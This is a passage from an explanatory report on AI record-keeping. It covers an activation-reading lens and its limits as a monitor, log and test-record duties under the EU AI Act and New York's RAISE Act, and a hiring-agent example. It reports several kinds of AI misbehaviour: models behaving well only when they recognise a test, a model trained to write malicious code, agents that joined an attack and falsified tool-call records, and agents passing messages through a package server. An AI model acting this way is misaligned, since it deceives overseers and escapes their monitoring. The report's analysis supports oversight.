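Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) stands for the activations at layer *ℓ* and token *t*. Multiplying an activation by *J_ℓ* and applying the model's usual final step gives every word or piece of a word a score. Those with the highest scores form the list. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the activation generally inclines the model to say, regardless of the current text.

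When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that weren't in the model's output. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model researchers had trained to write malicious code.

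The lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when a model was taking a safety test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model could show harmful tendencies it hadn't shown before. This is stronger evidence than a remark in a transcript, because the researchers changed the representation and the behaviour changed with it. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test.

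Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It works only with concepts that fit in a single token, though they describe extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It also covers only a small part of what the model does. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, models can speak fluently and recall simple facts without the representations that the lens reads. If an action comes from this more automatic processing, the lens might show no word that reveals it.

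The words also need interpretation. "Trick" could mean that the agent is planning a trick or that it suspects one, since the lens also picks up a model's suspicion of search results that contain hidden instructions. The researchers could understand the malicious model's words more easily because they knew what they had trained it to do. Before relying on the lens as a monitor, a developer would need to know how often it misses misbehaviour and raises false alarms, as Baker and colleagues measured for written reasoning.

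Storing activations for every episode would take far too much storage. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer would produce about two megabytes of activations per token. An episode of 91,000 tokens would need about 180 gigabytes, compared with less than half a megabyte for its text. Developers can instead recreate the activations almost exactly by running the saved text through the same checkpoint, as Prime Intellect's validators do when they check a contributor's work.

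This works only if the developer keeps the checkpoint and the raw text, including the complete chain of thought, because a summary of the reasoning would produce different activations. OpenAI has shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but if it still has the checkpoint, someone could use the lens, or a better method invented later, to look for evidence of why the agents joined in.

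## Legal duties to keep logs and test results: the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act

Developers keep most of the records described so far by choice, but two laws require some of them. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers only developers of very large models. Neither law requires developers to keep a transcript of every training episode.

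### What Article 12 covers

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Annex I lists product safety laws, and an AI system used as a safety component in a product covered by those laws can also be high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The logs have to help identify situations in which the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially. They also have to help the provider (the company that supplies the system) monitor it after sale, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it in operation.

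The text of Article 12 fits better with a reading of "lifetime" that excludes training. Two of the three purposes concern systems already in use. The only events that Article 12 specifies also concern use, and they apply to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A broader reading that includes training is still possible. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, links the tracking of training runs to Article 12 because engineers can use it to trace a fault back to the training data.

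*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), supports the narrower reading. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. An authority should be able to confirm from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs of training episodes would add little to that check, so Article 12 probably doesn't require tracking training runs, though doing so is good engineering.

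### Where training and test records belong

Test results go in a separate file, the technical documentation. The EU AI Act's *Article 11* requires the provider to write this file before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date and include at least the items in Annex IV. These include a description of the training methods, data and computing resources, and of what the system is meant to optimise. Annex IV also requires the testing metrics, information about the test data, and "test logs and all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. The signatures would help with the "many hands" problem by attaching a name to each test.

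The EU AI Act doesn't define "test logs". A provider could argue that a file of scores is enough, while an auditor would want full transcripts. Scores alone wouldn't show refusals like those of B4 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most agents, to document the training and testing process and the results of evaluations. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the training methods, the main design choices and the amount of computing used. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also describe in detail how they evaluated the models and what the results were. A provider could write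 all of this accurately without saving any training episodes.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, also commit to sending the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report gives the results of the relevant evaluations and explains how the company ran and scored them. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For an agent, these samples can be whole transcripts. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

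Five transcripts are enough to show what a test was like, and requiring them to be random makes it harder to pick flattering ones. But five are too few to catch uncommon behaviour reliably. If an agent cheats in 10% of episodes, five random transcripts will contain no cheating 59% of the time, so detecting it depends largely on the AI Office's right to ask for more.

The Code has limited legal force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, points out that following such a code doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the law. Providers can still use the Code to show compliance, but those that don't sign can show it by other means. A provider that doesn't sign would still owe the AI Office its evaluation results under Annex XI, but not the sample transcripts.

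### How long records last and who can see them

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market (Article 18) |
| Operating logs under the provider's control | Provider | Six months (Article 19) |
| Operating logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | Six months (Article 26) |
| Evaluation records of a model with systemic risk | Companies that signed the safety chapter | 10 years after the model goes on the market (Code of Practice) |
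| Material removed from a published safety document | Frontier developer | Five years (RAISE Act) |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists everything the ten-year rule covers. The list also includes quality-management records and the decisions of outside assessors, but not operating logs.

The EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A provider could decide that six months is enough. Suppose a company's agent rejects a job applicant, and a year later she learns that it rejected most women. The provider could already have deleted the log of what the agent did with her application. It would still have the technical documentation, which is kept for years, but that describes how the provider designed and tested the agent.

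Several authorities can demand these records. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can request a high-risk system's documentation and logs, and can have full access to its training and test data where their work requires it. The AI Office takes over, with some exceptions, when the same company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. It can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. Authorities that protect fundamental rights send their requests through the market surveillance authority, but keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

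When an agent is built on another company's model, the national authority may therefore supervise the agent while the AI Office supervises the model. An investigator would need to match records from both companies, so the agent's log should include the exact model version that the model supplier reported for each call.

The public has no right to any of these files. For most Annex III systems, Article 86 allows someone affected by a decision based on the system to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it, but the deployer doesn't have to hand over the log.

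### The new dates and an exemption

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For now, no provider has to meet Article 12. The European Parliament and Council give two reasonable grounds for the delay: the technical standards were late, and many countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities.

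Some systems will be exempt from the new rules even after those dates. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without Article 12 logs.

This exemption was designed with physical products in mind, and it is hard to apply to agents because their behaviour can change a great deal when a supplier updates the model. Replacing the model should count as a significant change, but the Omnibus doesn't settle this. Kapoor and colleagues found that some suppliers replace a model without changing its name, so the company selling the agent might not know that its exemption is in doubt.

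### Choosing which events to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't list the events that a hiring agent or a credit-scoring system should record. Two draft standards are meant to help. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems generally, and CEN's prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to Article 12.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the international draft, groups the reasons for making a log entry into three kinds:

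- Something happens in normal operation, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request.
- Automatic monitoring detects a problem, such as an attack, unwanted bias or a gradual change in the model's performance.
- A person overseeing the system intervenes.

The draft also has a short clause on logging the development of machine-learning models so that auditors can examine it. This is the closest either standard comes to covering training records, but it doesn't expand the legal duty in Article 12.

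CEN's draft requires the provider to start by identifying the hazardous situations a system could cause, then decide how much traceability each one needs, and reconsider which events to log as the system changes. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough to identify it and trace its cause. In the rejected job applicant's case, this would be a strong argument against deleting the log after six months.

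The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. If a recruiter is supposed to review every rejection and one goes out unreviewed, the log should record the missing review. Developers easily overlook such events because software usually writes a log entry only when something happens.

Choosing which events to log from a list of known risks can miss problems no one anticipated. Before July 2026, few people would have listed "agents use the package server as a message board" as an event to log. ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers can't fully know what matters until a system is running. For a language-model agent, the simplest solution is to store the full transcript and use the list to decide which events raise an alert.

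Neither standard is finished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that CEN's had gone out for comment. The standards catalogue still lists both as unpublished in Europe. CEN's standard is planned for 30 May 2027, and the European edition of the international standard for 14 June 2027. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the international standard with a 2026 number, so ISO may publish its own edition sooner.

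If the European dates hold, providers will have about six months to apply the standards before the first high-risk rules take effect. A provider that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the law, but only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Waiting for that citation could easily take up some of the six months.

### What New York's RAISE Act requires

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used for reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

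By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, unless it agrees another schedule, it must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally. The developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

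That five-year rule covers only information that the developer wrote into a document and then redacted. If a test transcript never went into the document, the developer could delete it the day after the test without breaking this rule.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act was much stricter. The National Law Review notes that the law as first signed required developers to record and keep information about their tests. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing procedure, and developers would have had to keep the records for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and the negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the article containing these requirements and replaced it with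 one that does not require developers to keep records detailed enough to repeat the tests.

Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The final text is close to California's law, SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* finds that the two laws require identical transparency reports. New York could have kept its record-keeping rule and still saved companies work by letting them use one report for both states.

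A third party couldn't repeat a test from the summary alone. To repeat ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, someone would need to know the harness and the reasoning effort, and a summary could leave out both. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But without the test records, a misleading summary would be hard to identify as such.

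Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and some of the agents falsified tool-call records. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. The report only has to give the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to attach or preserve any logs.

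Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The EU's maximum fine for breaking the duties described above is generally 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The RAISE Act lets the state office add reporting requirements by regulation, so the office could ask for more information about tests without a new law.

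### Illinois and independent audits

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original bill required large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed this requirement. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

An annual audit would let an outsider regularly ask for the records behind a company's claims, but how much the auditor could check would depend on what the company had kept. If a developer had deleted its 2027 test transcripts, an auditor in 2028 could read the summary and interview the staff but couldn't regrade the tests. An audit also needs a clear subject, because a company with a weak safety plan could do well on an audit that checked only whether it had followed the plan. The clause that New York repealed would have worked well alongside audits like those planned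 in Illinois, but no state has both.

### One hiring agent and its records

Suppose a small company builds an agent that reads job applications, writes to applicants and ranks them for a recruiter. It trains the agent by reinforcement learning, starting from another company's language model, and puts it on the EU market in January 2028. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so assume the agent counts as high-risk.

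| Record | What the EU AI Act requires | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Reward curve | Nothing specific, though Annex IV requires a description of what the agent is meant to optimise | None |
| Training transcripts | No duty to keep them, though an authority may be able to see any that exist | None |
| Test transcripts | Annex IV, if they count as "test logs" | 10 years |
| Benchmark table | Annex IV, as part of the metrics and test reports | 10 years |
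| Operating log | Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Six months |

The EU AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Reinforcement learning uses the agent's own episodes this way, so a market surveillance authority could argue that its right to see training data includes the transcripts of those episodes. As far as I can tell from the text, that argument would help only if the company still had the transcripts, because the duty to give access is separate from the duty to keep records.

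If the agent had learned to favour one nationality, an authority could find this in the operating log by comparing the ranks the agent gave to different groups. But the authority would need the training transcripts and the checkpoints to find out when the preference began and whether the reward encouraged it.

The RAISE Act doesn't cover any of these records, because a biased hiring agent is not a catastrophic risk. If the underlying language model is large enough, its developer has to publish summaries of its own risk assessments, but these wouldn't help explain why the agent rejected an applicant.

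### Cost, personal data and unread logs

ISO/IEC's drafters accept that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. The appliedAI Institute advises developers to weigh the costs and benefits of logging each new event. Article 11 lets small companies provide their technical documentation in a simplified form. For the hiring agent, storage would be a minor expense. At 10,000 applications a month and 0.4 megabytes per transcript, six months of transcripts would need 24 gigabytes. Staff time to decide what to log, protect the logs and read them would cost much more.

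Personal data is a more serious objection. The hiring agent's log would contain CVs, addresses and perhaps details of applicants' health. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German technology association's summary of the draft standards, recommends long-term storage only for logs that the law requires. Outsiders would need permission to see the logs, and would have to store them securely and delete them when no longer needed.

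Removing personal details protects applicants but can also hide discrimination, because without records of applicants' sex and ethnicity, nobody can easily compare how the agent treats different groups. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus partly addresses the problem by extending this permission to deployers. The hiring company could keep the sensitive details in a separate file with tighter access and link them to the log only for a bias check.

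The remaining objection is that companies will keep logs and never read them, as happened with some of OpenAI's warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. The EU AI Act does require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and deployers to monitor the systems they use. But the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the provider's monitoring plan, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires the state office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not the quarterly summaries.

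*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the hiring example, an ordinary log might show that a recruiter approved 200 rejections. A log that also stored the time of each approval could show that she took four minutes to approve them all. Article 12 specifically requires the names of the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification, so the hiring agent's log would probably include approval times only if its provider had identified careless approval as a risk.
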